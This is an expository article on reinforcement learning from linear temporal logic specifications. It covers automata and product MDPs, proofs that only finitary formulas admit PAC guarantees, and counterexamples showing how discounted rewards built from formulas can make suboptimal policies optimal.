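# Reinforcement learning from temporal-logic specifications: what can be guaranteed and why it works in practice

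## What does it mean to learn a task written in temporal logic?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's control program, by trial and error. Usually a designer states the task as a reward, a number that the agent receives after every step, and the agent learns to maximise the total. Good rewards are hard to write. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must move boxes without collisions. Its designer has to decide when to reward the robot, how to weigh a delivery against a crash, and how much feedback to give along the way, and these decisions shape what the robot learns to do.

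Another way to state a task is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing infinite sequences of events. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. "Always avoid obstacles, and visit A and B again and again" is one short formula in LTL, and any sequence of events either satisfies it or does not. Researchers have built many algorithms that learn from such formulas, but they have also proved that, for most kinds of formula, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal result in every environment.

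### The environment, the agent and the simulator

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′. That probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

*Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) uses a small MDP. A robot moves around a building with eight rooms and one corridor, which makes nine states. From the corridor, the robot can try to enter any room. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays in the corridor. Four of the rooms are forbidden, and the robot has to keep entering two of the others, here called A and B, forever.

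A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's action. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Once the policy is fixed, the run, which is the infinite sequence of states and actions that results, depends only on chance.

In reinforcement learning, the agent knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, which it learns about through a simulator. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the simulator with two commands: reset() puts the environment back in a starting state, and step(a) carries out action a and returns the next state. The simulator may be software or the physical robot itself. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that a reset isn't always available. Process control and autonomous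 monitoring, for example, offer no natural moment to start again, so the agent has to learn in a single continuous run.

### Writing the task as a formula

LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the robot is in A", rather than directly from states. A labelling function L specifies which propositions hold in each state. A run produces a sequence of labels, and the formula is true or false of that sequence. The same formula can therefore be used in many environments, as long as each has its own labelling.

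Besides the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), LTL has four temporal operators:

- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step ("always").
- φ U ψ: ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before it ("until").

The combinations do most of the work. GF A means that at every moment a visit to A still lies ahead, so the robot visits A infinitely often. FG A means that from some moment on the robot stays in A for good. The robot's task is

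G ¬obstacle ∧ GF A ∧ GF B

where "obstacle" labels the forbidden rooms. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, give the same task in colours: a simulated robot on a continuous plane has to oscillate between green and blue regions and never touch yellow.

Formulas are easier to get right than rewards, but mistakes are still possible. The task "reach yellow, then red" is F(yellow ∧ XF red), but *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) gives it as F(yellow) ∧ X(F(red)), which also allows a run that visits red first and yellow afterwards.

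### Why the value of a policy is a probability

A single run either satisfies the formula or fails it, with nothing in between. Because the environment is random, the same policy can produce runs of both kinds. The natural measure of a policy π is therefore its satisfaction probability,

V(π) = P( L(s₀) L(s₁) L(s₂) … ⊨ φ ),

where s₀, s₁, s₂ … are the states of a run under π and ⊨ stands for "satisfies". The learning problem is to find a policy that makes V(π) as large as possible.

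Satisfaction probability does not account for how long a task takes. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe an MDP with two actions at the start and the task F goal. The first action reaches the goal at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent permanently stuck. The second leads to a waiting state, from which each step reaches the goal with a small probability. The second action has the higher satisfaction probability, 1, even if the wait averages a million steps. Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, so they would often learn to take the first action. This is one reason rewards built from a formula can lead to the wrong policy.

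The measure is just as strict about rare failures. Suppose every lap between A and B carries an unavoidable one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting an obstacle. The robot completes ten laps with probability 99% and a thousand laps with probability 37%. The probability that it completes infinitely many is 0, so its satisfaction probability is the same as that of a robot that always hits an obstacle on its first lap.

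### Why the agent needs memory

When the robot is in the corridor, it should go to whichever room, A or B, it did not just visit. But the state is the same whichever room it last visited. A policy that always picks the same action in the corridor will keep visiting one room forever and never enter the other.

The robot could also toss a coin in the corridor, since it would then choose each room infinitely often with probability 1. But randomness cannot always replace memory. If the task is to visit A and then leave through a one-way door, a robot that tosses a coin may leave before visiting A. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) let their learning algorithms return history-dependent policies because the optimal policy for an LTL formula can depend on history.

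How much history is enough? For LTL the answer is always a finite amount, and an automaton keeps track of it. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads the labels of a run one by one, changing its own state as it goes, and accepts the run if accepting transitions (or, in some versions, accepting states) occur infinitely often. Two states are enough for GF A ∧ GF B: "A next" and "B next". A third, "failed", takes care of the obstacles. If A and B do not overlap, the whole machine is this:

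| Current state | Reads no label | Reads A | Reads B | Reads obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A next (start) | A next | B next | A next | failed |
| B next | B next | B next | A next (accepting) | failed |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The accepting transition occurs each time the robot completes a round of A followed by B. It occurs infinitely often exactly when the robot visits both rooms infinitely often and never meets an obstacle.

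Whether the robot learns to satisfy the formula depends on which facts the automaton stores. Oura and colleagues trained their robot with three methods, each using a different automaton. The first automaton fixed the order of visits, like the one above, and led to a policy that satisfies the formula. The second had one memory bit for A and one for B. It also led to a policy that satisfies the formula, and learning was faster because the robot could earn reward in either order. The third recorded only whether the robot had entered a forbidden room. As long as the robot had avoided those rooms, this automaton was in the same state every time the robot stood in the corridor, and the learned policy failed for the reason given above.

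For some formulas, such as FG up, a Büchi automaton has to guess the moment from which "up" will hold forever. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton confines the guessing to special jumps, which the agent treats as extra actions. Some automata that guess are unusable because the best guess may depend on future events. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the usable ones, and every LTL formula can be translated into one.

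### From a formula to a target

The product MDP combines the environment and the automaton, so each of its states is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the automaton moves from q to the state q′ listed in its table for q and the label of s′. With the nine-state building and the three-state automaton, the product has at most 27 states.

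In the product, the corridor appears once with "A next" and once with "B next", so a memoryless policy can choose differently in the two cases. Such a policy can achieve the best possible result. In the original environment, it becomes a finite-memory policy with the automaton as its memory. The learner doesn't have to build the product in advance. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) note in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that it can update the environment state and the automaton state separately after each step and combine them into a product state.

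What should the agent aim for in the product? The useful notion is the end component: a set of states and actions within which the agent can stay for ever and reach every state from every other. Suppose, to keep the example simple, that from A and from B the robot can only return to the corridor or stay put. Then these four pairs form an end component:

(corridor, A next) → (A, B next) → (corridor, B next) → (B, A next) → (corridor, A next)

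The move into B is an accepting transition, which makes this an accepting end component. Once inside, the robot can keep going round it forever and satisfy the formula with probability 1. In a finite MDP, every run settles into some end component with probability 1, and a run that settles into one without an accepting transition fails. The infinite task can therefore be treated as a reachability problem, which Kazemi and colleagues state as maximising the probability of reaching an accepting end component.

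If the probabilities are known, a computer can solve this in polynomial time, finding the end components by graph search and the best route to them by linear programming. The problem is harder for an agent that doesn't know the probabilities. Suppose that each attempt to leave the corridor carries a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping into a forbidden room. The four pairs are then no longer closed, so they are no longer an end component. The best satisfaction probability in the building drops from 1 to 0, but the agent could practise for years without seeing a slip.

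### Kinds of formula

The formula determines how much finite experience can reveal. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted LTL formulas into a hierarchy of seven classes, which Yang and colleagues use to show which formulas are learnable. Three standard control tasks fit into this hierarchy. In Cart-Pole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in Mountain-Car it has to get a car to a goal, and in Pendulum it swings a pendulum upright and holds it there.

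| Class | What settles the formula | Example | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | a fixed number of initial steps | up ∧ X up | keep the pole up for two steps |
| Safety | something bad never happens | G up | Cart-Pole |
| Reachability ("guarantee" in the hierarchy) | something good happens at least once | F goal | Mountain-Car |
| Obligation | a logical combination of safety and reachability | F goal ∧ G ¬obstacle | deliver a box without a collision |
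| Recurrence | something good happens infinitely often | GF A | patrol a room |
| Persistence | something bad happens only finitely often | FG up | Pendulum |
| Reactivity | a logical combination of recurrence and persistence | GF A ∧ FG up | keep patrolling, and in the end stop falling over |

A formula is finitary exactly when it is both a safety formula and a reachability formula. Recurrence and persistence each contain all the classes above them in the table, and reactivity contains every formula. The safety formula G ¬obstacle is therefore also a recurrence formula. Joining recurrence formulas with "and" gives another recurrence formula, so the robot's whole task is one.

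A finite run can refute G up, because the pole may fall, but it can never confirm it. A finite run can confirm F goal by reaching the goal, but it can never refute it. It can neither confirm nor refute GF A, because a robot that has visited A a thousand times may never return, and one that has not yet visited A may still go on to visit it infinitely often. Cart-Pole with a cut-off at 500 steps is a different task from G up because it is finitary, meaning that a run's success or failure is always settled within a fixed number of steps.

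### What counts as having learned the task

The strongest of the usual standards is the PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". The user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm observes N transitions and returns a policy π, and it has to ensure that

P( V(π) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where V* is the best satisfaction probability that any policy achieves in that environment. The number N is the sample complexity. It may depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. This is what lets the agent compute in advance when it may stop. Yang and colleagues also require N to grow only polynomially, while Jothimurugan and colleagues allow any function. For ordinary discounted rewards, algorithms with PAC guarantees exist.

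Convergence in the limit is a weaker guarantee that the policy becomes optimal as the number of samples goes to infinity. Alur, Bansal and colleagues stress in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that such an algorithm may come with no bound on the number of samples it needs, and that how fast it converges can depend on the unknown transition probabilities. An algorithm with this guarantee may therefore still have a useless policy after a billion steps.

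Experimental papers mostly report a third measure, the average score in tests. The experimenter runs the trained policy repeatedly, each time for a limited number of steps, and counts the successes. The score is evidence about one policy in one environment over that many steps. The robot with the one-in-a-thousand slip would score about 99% in tests of ten laps, even though its probability of satisfying the specification is 0.

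Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula admits a PAC guarantee across all environments only if it is finitary, which excludes the patrolling robot and the Cart-Pole, Mountain-Car and Pendulum tasks as written above. Yet Jackermeier and Abate trained agents in continuous environments, tested them on formulas they had not seen in training, including infinite-horizon ones, and reported that the agents satisfied a wide range of them. Both results can be correct. Finite tests may measure something easier than what the theorems rule out, or realistic environments may lack the features that make the worst cases hard. The worst case over all environments with a given number of states may also be too coarse a measure to predict anything about a particular robot. These explanations are compatible, and how much of the gap between theory and practice each accounts for is an open question.

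### Three meanings of "safe"

In this field the word "safe" can refer to the objective, to the training, or to a proof about the finished policy.

A safety formula in the objective, such as G ¬obstacle, makes the agent prefer policies that avoid obstacles, but only as part of satisfying the whole formula. A run that hits an obstacle and a run that stops visiting B count equally as failures. If the only way to B carries a one-time 30% risk of collision, the optimal policy takes that risk, because a robot that stays at home is certain to fail.

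Safety during training concerns the mistakes an agent makes while learning. Software can be reset after a crash, but a physical robot may be destroyed. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a learned model of the environment to reduce violations during training, an approach they call "cautious". This is a weaker aim than preventing all violations, but an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings may be unable to rule out a first violation.

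A proof about the final policy doesn't cover how the agent learned it. Jothimurugan and colleagues treat such verification as a separate field, one that is difficult because the policy is often a neural network and the proof has to cover what happens when that network acts repeatedly. A policy may be proved safe even if the agent crashed ten thousand simulated robots while learning it, and training without a single collision doesn't ensure that anyone can prove anything about the resulting policy.

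## Why can no algorithm guarantee success in every environment?

Take the formula F h, "eventually reach h". To prove that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for it, Yang and colleagues use two environments with three states each. The agent starts in a waiting state g. Sooner or later it moves either to the goal h or to a trap q, and it can never leave either of them. It has two actions, and with both of them it stays in g with probability 1 − p. The environments differ only in where an action leads when the agent does move:

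| Action in g | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | goal h with probability p | trap q with probability p |
| a₂ | trap q with probability p | goal h with probability p |

In environment 1 the agent should always take a₁. It then reaches h with probability 1, however small p is. In environment 2 it should always take a₂. The agent doesn't know p or which environment it is in.

### The proof for "eventually reach h"

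No policy does well in both environments. To see this, imagine running one policy in both at once, with the same dice. As long as the agent stays in g, the two histories are identical, so the policy picks the same actions. The wait ends at the same step in both environments and after the same action, which leads to h in one environment and to q in the other. Exactly one of the two runs satisfies the formula, and therefore

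V₁(π) + V₂(π) = 1,

where V₁ and V₂ are the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments. The best possible value is 1 in each, so if ε is below 1/2, no policy is within ε of optimal in both. A policy that tosses a coin at every step gets 1/2 in each. A policy that uses its history to keep learning during the run does no better, because the first informative event also ends the run's chances of changing course.

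Now suppose that the algorithm has observed N transitions and none of them left g. It would have seen exactly the same thing in the other environment, so it has no basis for choosing between a₁ and a₂. Whatever rule it uses to pick a policy, in at least one of the two environments that policy is near-optimal with probability at most 1/2. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N. In that environment the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N, and a PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ:

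½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, which means that the algorithm may fail one time in ten, the bound comes to:

| p | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

At one step per second, 1.6 million samples take about 19 days. With a one-in-a-billion chance per step, the agent would need 51 years.

The designer has to fix N in advance, without knowing p. If the designer chooses a billion samples, an environment with p = 10⁻⁹ needs 1.6 billion. The bound grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no formula for N, polynomial or not, is large enough for every environment.

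How the agent explores makes no difference. Yang and colleagues allow the algorithm to reset at any time, and their proof even covers algorithms that can sample the next state from any state and action they choose. Such an algorithm can take all its samples from g and still observe nothing useful.

The bound can't be raised for this pair of environments, because a learner that stays in g until it first sees an exit, and guesses if it never sees one, fails with probability exactly ½(1 − p)^N. If the agent were given p = 0.1, it could stop after 16 samples with a valid guarantee.

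### From one formula to all formulas about an unbounded future

The same pair of environments shows that no algorithm can guarantee success for G ¬q ("never enter q"), because a run that avoids the trap reaches the goal with probability 1. For other formulas, Yang and colleagues change the labels on the states and expand the waiting state into a loop. This requires the formula to have a pattern that can repeat for any length of time without settling whether the formula is true.

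They call such a pattern an uncommittable word. It consists of an opening w_a followed by a block w_b that repeats forever. Suppose that the formula is true of this infinite sequence. The sequence is uncommittable if there are also a block w_c and a block w_d such that the formula is false of

w_a, then w_b repeated i times, then w_c, then w_d forever,

for every i. However long the good pattern has lasted, a bad ending is still possible. There is a mirror-image version in which the repeating pattern makes the formula false and a good ending is always still possible. Some examples:

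| Formula | Pattern that repeats | If it repeats forever | Ending that reverses this |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | steps without the goal | false | reach the goal once |
| G up | the pole is up | true | the pole falls once |
| GF A | the robot is in A | true | never visit A again |
| G ¬obstacle ∧ GF A ∧ GF B | one lap between A and B | true | hit an obstacle once |
| up ∧ X up | none | | |

In the construction for the patrolling robot, the robot does laps between A and B and chooses between two actions at the end of each lap. With probability 1 − p, the choice has no effect and the robot starts another lap. With probability p, one action takes it to a part of the building where it can patrol safely forever, and the other sends it into an obstacle. The second environment swaps the effects of the two actions. Apart from runs that repeat the laps forever, which have probability 0, a run satisfies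 the formula exactly when it reaches the safe part. The task is therefore equivalent to F h, and the same lower bound holds.

It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has such a pattern. Yang and colleagues translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a relative of the Büchi automaton that can handle any LTL formula without nondeterministic choices. If no accepting cycle in this automaton has a path to a rejecting cycle, then the formula is certain to be true as soon as a run enters an accepting cycle, which makes it a reachability formula. So any formula that is *not* a reachability formula has an accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting one, and the labels along this route are the blocks w_a to w_d. By the same reasoning, any formula that is not a safety formula has a rejecting cycle with a path to an accepting one. The finitary formulas are exactly those that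 are both safety and reachability formulas, so every other formula has at least one of the two patterns.

This proves the "only if" half of their theorem, which states that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. The construction does not work for finitary formulas because their fixed horizon limits how long the agent can be kept waiting.

### Why a small error in the model can be fatal

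Alur, Bansal, Bastani and Jothimurugan independently proved a similar result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, showing that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for safety specifications. Their theorem is narrower because it shows only that some safety specification is unlearnable, while Yang and colleagues' result covers every non-finitary formula. But their paper also explains why learning fails.

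Their example amounts to a choice between two rooms. The agent starts in room 1 and can stay there or move permanently to room 2. Room 1 is safe in environment 1, and room 2 is safe in environment 2. In the other room, the agent falls into an unsafe state with a small probability d at each step. A policy that is within ε of optimal in environment 1 must stay in room 1 forever with probability at least 1 − ε. In environment 2, the same policy eventually falls with probability at least 1 − ε. Again, no policy is within ε of optimal in both environments if ε is below 1/2.

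Alur and colleagues use a slightly different definition of learning, in which the algorithm outputs a new policy after every step and may output at most N bad ones. Suppose an algorithm keeps to this limit with probability 0.9. Choose d small enough that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent sees no fall while the algorithm outputs its first 2N + 1 policies. Then, in each of the two environments, with probability at least 0.8, the agent sees no fall and most of these policies are good for that environment.

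But an agent that sees no fall has the same experience as it would in a third environment, where both rooms are safe. In that third environment, the probability that most of its policies are good for environment 1 would therefore have to be at least 0.8, and so would the probability that most are good for environment 2. This is a contradiction, because the two events cannot happen together, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1, not the required 1.6 or more.

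The transition probabilities of the two environments differ by at most d, which can be as small as we like. Yet the optimal policy for environment 1, which is to stay in room 1, succeeds with probability 1 there and with probability 0 in environment 2. Alur and colleagues call a specification robust if an optimal policy for a slightly wrong model is still close to optimal in the true environment. LTL specifications are not robust in this sense, which they credit to earlier work by Littman and colleagues. The same thing happens in the mirrored environments, where "always take a₁" goes from certain success to certain failure although no probability changes by more than p.

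The infinite horizon causes the jump, as it does for the patrolling robot that risks a collision on every lap. For any fixed number of steps n, the probability of surviving in the dangerous room, (1 − d)^n, changes smoothly with d. Over an infinite run, that probability is 1 if d is exactly 0 and 0 if d is any larger, and no finite sample can show that d is exactly 0.

Discounted reward behaves very differently. Suppose that the agent earns a reward of 1 for each safe step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Staying in a room with danger d is then worth

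1 / (1 − γ(1 − d)).

This comes to 100 when d = 0 and to 99.99 when d is one in a million, so an agent that overlooks the danger loses about 0.01% of its reward. In general, Jothimurugan and colleagues note, the discounted value of a policy is a continuous function of the transition probabilities. A standard result called the simulation lemma makes this quantitative by bounding the loss that errors in the model can cause. The agent can therefore work out in advance how accurately it has to estimate the probabilities, and stop once it reaches that accuracy. This is possible only because discounting gives almost no weight to rewards after the first thousand steps.

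Yang's doctoral thesis, *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (2025), gives a more general condition that covers discounted reward. An objective is PAC-learnable if a computer can evaluate it to any desired accuracy and if it is uniformly continuous, which roughly means that changes far enough in the future make almost no difference to a run's value. Non-finitary formulas violate the second requirement because, for any number of steps, there are two runs that agree for that long but have different values, one 1 and the other 0.

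### Checking a policy is no easier

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) show in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that the same obstacle arises even when the policy is given and samples are used only to check that it reaches the target with probability 1. They study a kind of proof called a ranking supermartingale, which gives each state a non-negative number, its rank. Outside the target, the rank must fall on average by at least some fixed amount per step. Since it cannot fall below zero, the agent must reach the target with probability 1.

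Suppose a policy in a waiting state reaches the target with probability p at each step. If the waiting state has rank 1 and the target has rank 0, the rank falls by p per step on average. These ranks prove that the policy eventually reaches the target with probability 1 only if p is positive. A verifier that relies on samples cannot determine whether p is positive until one of them reaches the target. Observing this with probability 1 − δ takes log δ / log(1 − p) samples, which is 2,302 for δ = 0.1 and p = 0.001 and grows without limit as p shrinks.

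Akshay and colleagues also conclude that no algorithm can learn such a proof from samples alone. Their argument has a gap, because they assume that the learner must see the rare transition before it can answer correctly. In a chain this simple, the learner could guess the ranks above, which are right for every positive p. We can close the gap with two environments in which the policy passes through the same two waiting states in opposite orders on its way to the target, because no single ranking is valid in both.

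### How existing algorithms fare on the example

Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on their mirrored environment, with the task F h. They tested 15 algorithms, combining five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning rules (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA(λ)). They used five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 values of N from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the training many times and estimated how often the algorithm returned a policy within ε = 0.1 of optimal. They then examined how many samples it took for this success rate to reach 0.9.

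For each p, the success rate rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as N grows, and the rise starts at a larger N when p is smaller. The other algorithms gave similar results. Bad tuning is an unlikely explanation, since Yang and colleagues had chosen the learning rates and the amount of exploration so that all the algorithms would converge within 100,000 steps. Someone training an agent in an unknown environment doesn't know which curve applies, so they can't infer the success rate from the number of samples.

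The paper describes the number of samples needed as growing "exponentially" as p decreases, and the thesis repeats the word. The bound they prove grows much more slowly, roughly like 1/p. Making p ten times smaller requires roughly ten times as many samples. The word may refer to how p was varied. Each of the five values is about 3.2 times smaller than the one before, so a quantity proportional to 1/p grows by a factor of about 3.2 at each step, which is exponential in the number of steps. A particular algorithm could also need more samples than the lower bound. But the theorem doesn't imply exponential growth in 1/p, and the number of samples needed by a simple learner that waits for the first exit doesn't grow that fast.

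In a second test, the agent has to reach a goal on a grid where some cells are traps. Moves often fail and leave the agent where it was. Yang and colleagues varied the probability of failure from 0.9 to 0.6 and report the same pattern. This is weaker evidence about rare events, because a move still succeeds at least one time in ten. The two tests confirm that existing algorithms need more samples when important transitions are less likely. They don't measure how often important transitions are extremely rare in robots or simulators, since one test environment comes from the proof and the other is a small grid.

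### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the environment. They show that for every number of samples, there is an environment in which that number is too small. They don't show that hard environments are common, or that there is an environment in which no number of samples is enough. In the mirrored pair with p = 0.1, for example, 16 samples are plenty. Perez and colleagues trace the need for such knowledge to earlier work by Daca and colleagues, who had remarked that statistical guarantees require some information about the system. That information could be the smallest transition probability p_min or a limit on how long the environment takes to settle down.

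The theorems also concern only the number of samples an agent needs. Yang and colleagues leave computing time out of their definition, so the impossibility holds even for an agent with unlimited computing power. A larger neural network or a faster processor cannot make up for a transition that the agent has never seen. The theorems are no evidence that the computation is hard once the agent has enough samples.

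Convergence in the limit remains possible. In the mirrored environments, a patient agent eventually sees an exit with probability 1, and from then on it knows the right action. In 2021, Alur and colleagues still considered it an open problem whether some algorithm converges in this way for all LTL formulas. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) was the first to solve it, according to Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026). Their paper gives an algorithm for reachability that, with probability 1, returns only optimal policies from some point on. When that point comes depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the result is consistent with the theorems.

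The same problem arises in continuous environments. Let the state be a number between 0 and 3, and let the three unit intervals stand for g, h and q. At each step the agent moves between intervals with the same probabilities as before and lands at a random point inside the new one. An algorithm with a guarantee for all continuous environments would have to handle this one, and it would then also solve the mirrored pair. So if deep reinforcement learning does satisfy unbounded formulas in continuous simulators, and doesn't just pass tests of limited length, those simulators must have some property besides continuity that this example lacks. Alur and colleagues suggested that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible.

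## Why can rewards built from a formula teach the wrong policy?

Standard learning algorithms maximise rewards, so most researchers who start from a formula first turn it into a reward. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual recipe:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton.
2. Combine the automaton with the environment into a product MDP.
3. Attach rewards to the product, typically 1 for each accepting transition and 0 for every other.
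4. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the product.

The patrolling robot, for example, earns one point per lap. A common choice for step 4 is Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a), for each state and action of the product, of the discounted reward that will follow. After each step, the agent moves this estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for its best next action. In a finite MDP the estimates converge to the correct values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

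Step 3 is the weak point. A run satisfies the formula if accepting transitions occur infinitely often, regardless of when the first one occurs or how far apart they are, but the discounted reward depends on both.

### Discounting penalises delay

The four-state MDP of Jothimurugan and colleagues, with its choice between a gamble and a long wait, shows how large the effect of delay can be. Call the 50% gamble a₁ and the wait a₂, and let ε be the probability of reaching the goal at each step from the waiting state (here a transition probability, not the error in a PAC guarantee). If the agent earns 1 for every step it spends in the goal, which it never leaves, the discounted values are

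a₁: γ / (2(1 − γ))

a₂: εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)).

Dividing both by γ/(1 − γ), the value of reaching the goal in one step for certain, leaves 1/2 for a₁ and γε / (1 − γ + γε) for a₂. The agent therefore prefers a₁, the worse action, whenever

γε / (1 − γ + γε) < 1/2, which simplifies to ε < (1 − γ)/γ.

This threshold is about 0.0101 for γ = 0.99 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, a₁ has a discounted value of 49.5 and a₂ only 8.9. A learner that perfectly maximizes discounted reward would therefore take a₁ and fail half the time, even though a₂ is certain to succeed after an average wait of a thousand steps.

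Discounting by γ has the same effect as ending the run with probability 1 − γ after every step, and γε / (1 − γ + γε) is the probability that the agent gets from the waiting state to the goal before the run ends. With γ = 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average, so it usually ends before a wait of a thousand steps is over. The loss can also be much greater than one half. If a₁ succeeded only one time in a hundred, the agent would still choose it whenever ε was below about 0.0001.

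A designer who knew ε could choose γ close enough to 1, but ε is one of the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that, for the task F goal, there are states, actions and labels for which every discounted reward, with any γ below 1, makes a wrong policy optimal under some transition probabilities. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history.

Their proof uses the same four states. Suppose a designer has fixed the reward and γ. If a₁ always reaches the goal and waiting (a₂) never does, the reward must favour a₁ by some margin m. Because of discounting, all rewards after some step t are together worth less than m/2. Now suppose the probabilities change slightly, so that a₁ fails very occasionally and waiting always succeeds eventually but almost always takes more than t steps. The discounted values hardly change, so a₁ still has the higher value, but a₂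 is now the only action that reaches the goal with probability 1. A similar argument works for safety formulas.

Finitary formulas don't have this problem. The designer can wait until the fixed horizon H has passed, then give a reward of 1 if the run satisfied the formula and 0 if it didn't. Every run receives its reward at the same time, so discounting cannot change how the policies rank.

### Discounting favours frequent rewards

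Moving γ closer to 1 can also make things worse. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example with two actions. Action A leads to a loop with an accepting visit every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop with an accepting visit at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. A satisfies the formula with probability 1 and B with probability α. But A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so a discounted learner prefers B whenever

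α > 1/(1 + γ).

This threshold is 0.67 for γ = 0.5 and 0.503 for γ = 0.99. The paper gives it as 1/2, its limit as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, the agent would choose an action that fails 49% of the time over one that never fails, because successful runs collect points twice as fast.

The two faults can occur together, for example in an environment that begins with a coin toss. Heads leads to this choice, with α = 0.9, and tails leads to the four-state one, with ε = 0.01. The agent chooses correctly after heads only if γ is below about 0.11, and after tails only if γ is above 0.99, so no value of γ works for both.

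### Rewards from Rabin automata

Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt at such a translation in 2014. They used a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) of sets of transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in Gᵢ infinitely often and transitions in Bᵢ only finitely often. They built one reward function from each pair, with a positive reward for transitions in Gᵢ and a penalty for those in Bᵢ. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then so does the best policy for one of these reward functions, provided the penalty and discount factor are large enough.

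*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) refuted this with a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner. The two neighbouring cells are labelled g₀ and g₁, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The agent can either rest or go. Going takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The task is to reach either g₀ or g₁ and stay there forever, without ever entering the forbidden cell. The agent can easily do this by going once and then resting wherever it lands.

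But each of the two pairs rewards only one of the good cells. An agent that lands in the other good cell tries to return to the start for another attempt, risking the forbidden cell each time. Hahn and colleagues calculate that it succeeds with probability 1/(2 − p) under one reward and 1/(1 + p) under the other. For p = 1/2, both are 2/3, although the correct policy succeeds with probability 1. The designer cannot pick the right pair in advance, because chance decides which cell the agent reaches.

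Büchi automata have no pairs to choose from, but rewards built from them can still teach the wrong policy. In Hahn and colleagues' other counterexample, which has a single Büchi condition, the agent takes an unnecessary gamble because it earns rewards more often if the gamble succeeds.

### Discounting only at accepting transitions

Hahn and colleagues' solution changes the environment as well as the reward. They add a sink state to the product. After each accepting transition, the agent moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as normal. The agent's new task is to reach the sink. The learning program simulates this random choice itself, so it doesn't need to know the environment's probabilities.

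Let N be the number of accepting transitions in a run of the original product. The run reaches the sink with probability

1 − ζ^N.

If N is infinite, this is 1, no matter how late or rare the accepting transitions are. If N is 0, it is 0. The only errors come from runs that make some accepting transitions and then no more, because these runs fail the formula but still score more than 0.

*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that Bozkurt and colleagues introduced in 2020. The agent earns 1 − γ_B in each accepting state. The discount factor is γ_B in accepting states and a larger number γ everywhere else. In the original scheme γ is below 1, so delay still reduces the return, and in the four-state example the agent still takes the gamble whenever ε is below (1 − γ)/γ. If γ is exactly 1, the rewards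 of a run add up to 1 − γ_B^N, which is Hahn and colleagues' score with γ_B in place of ζ.

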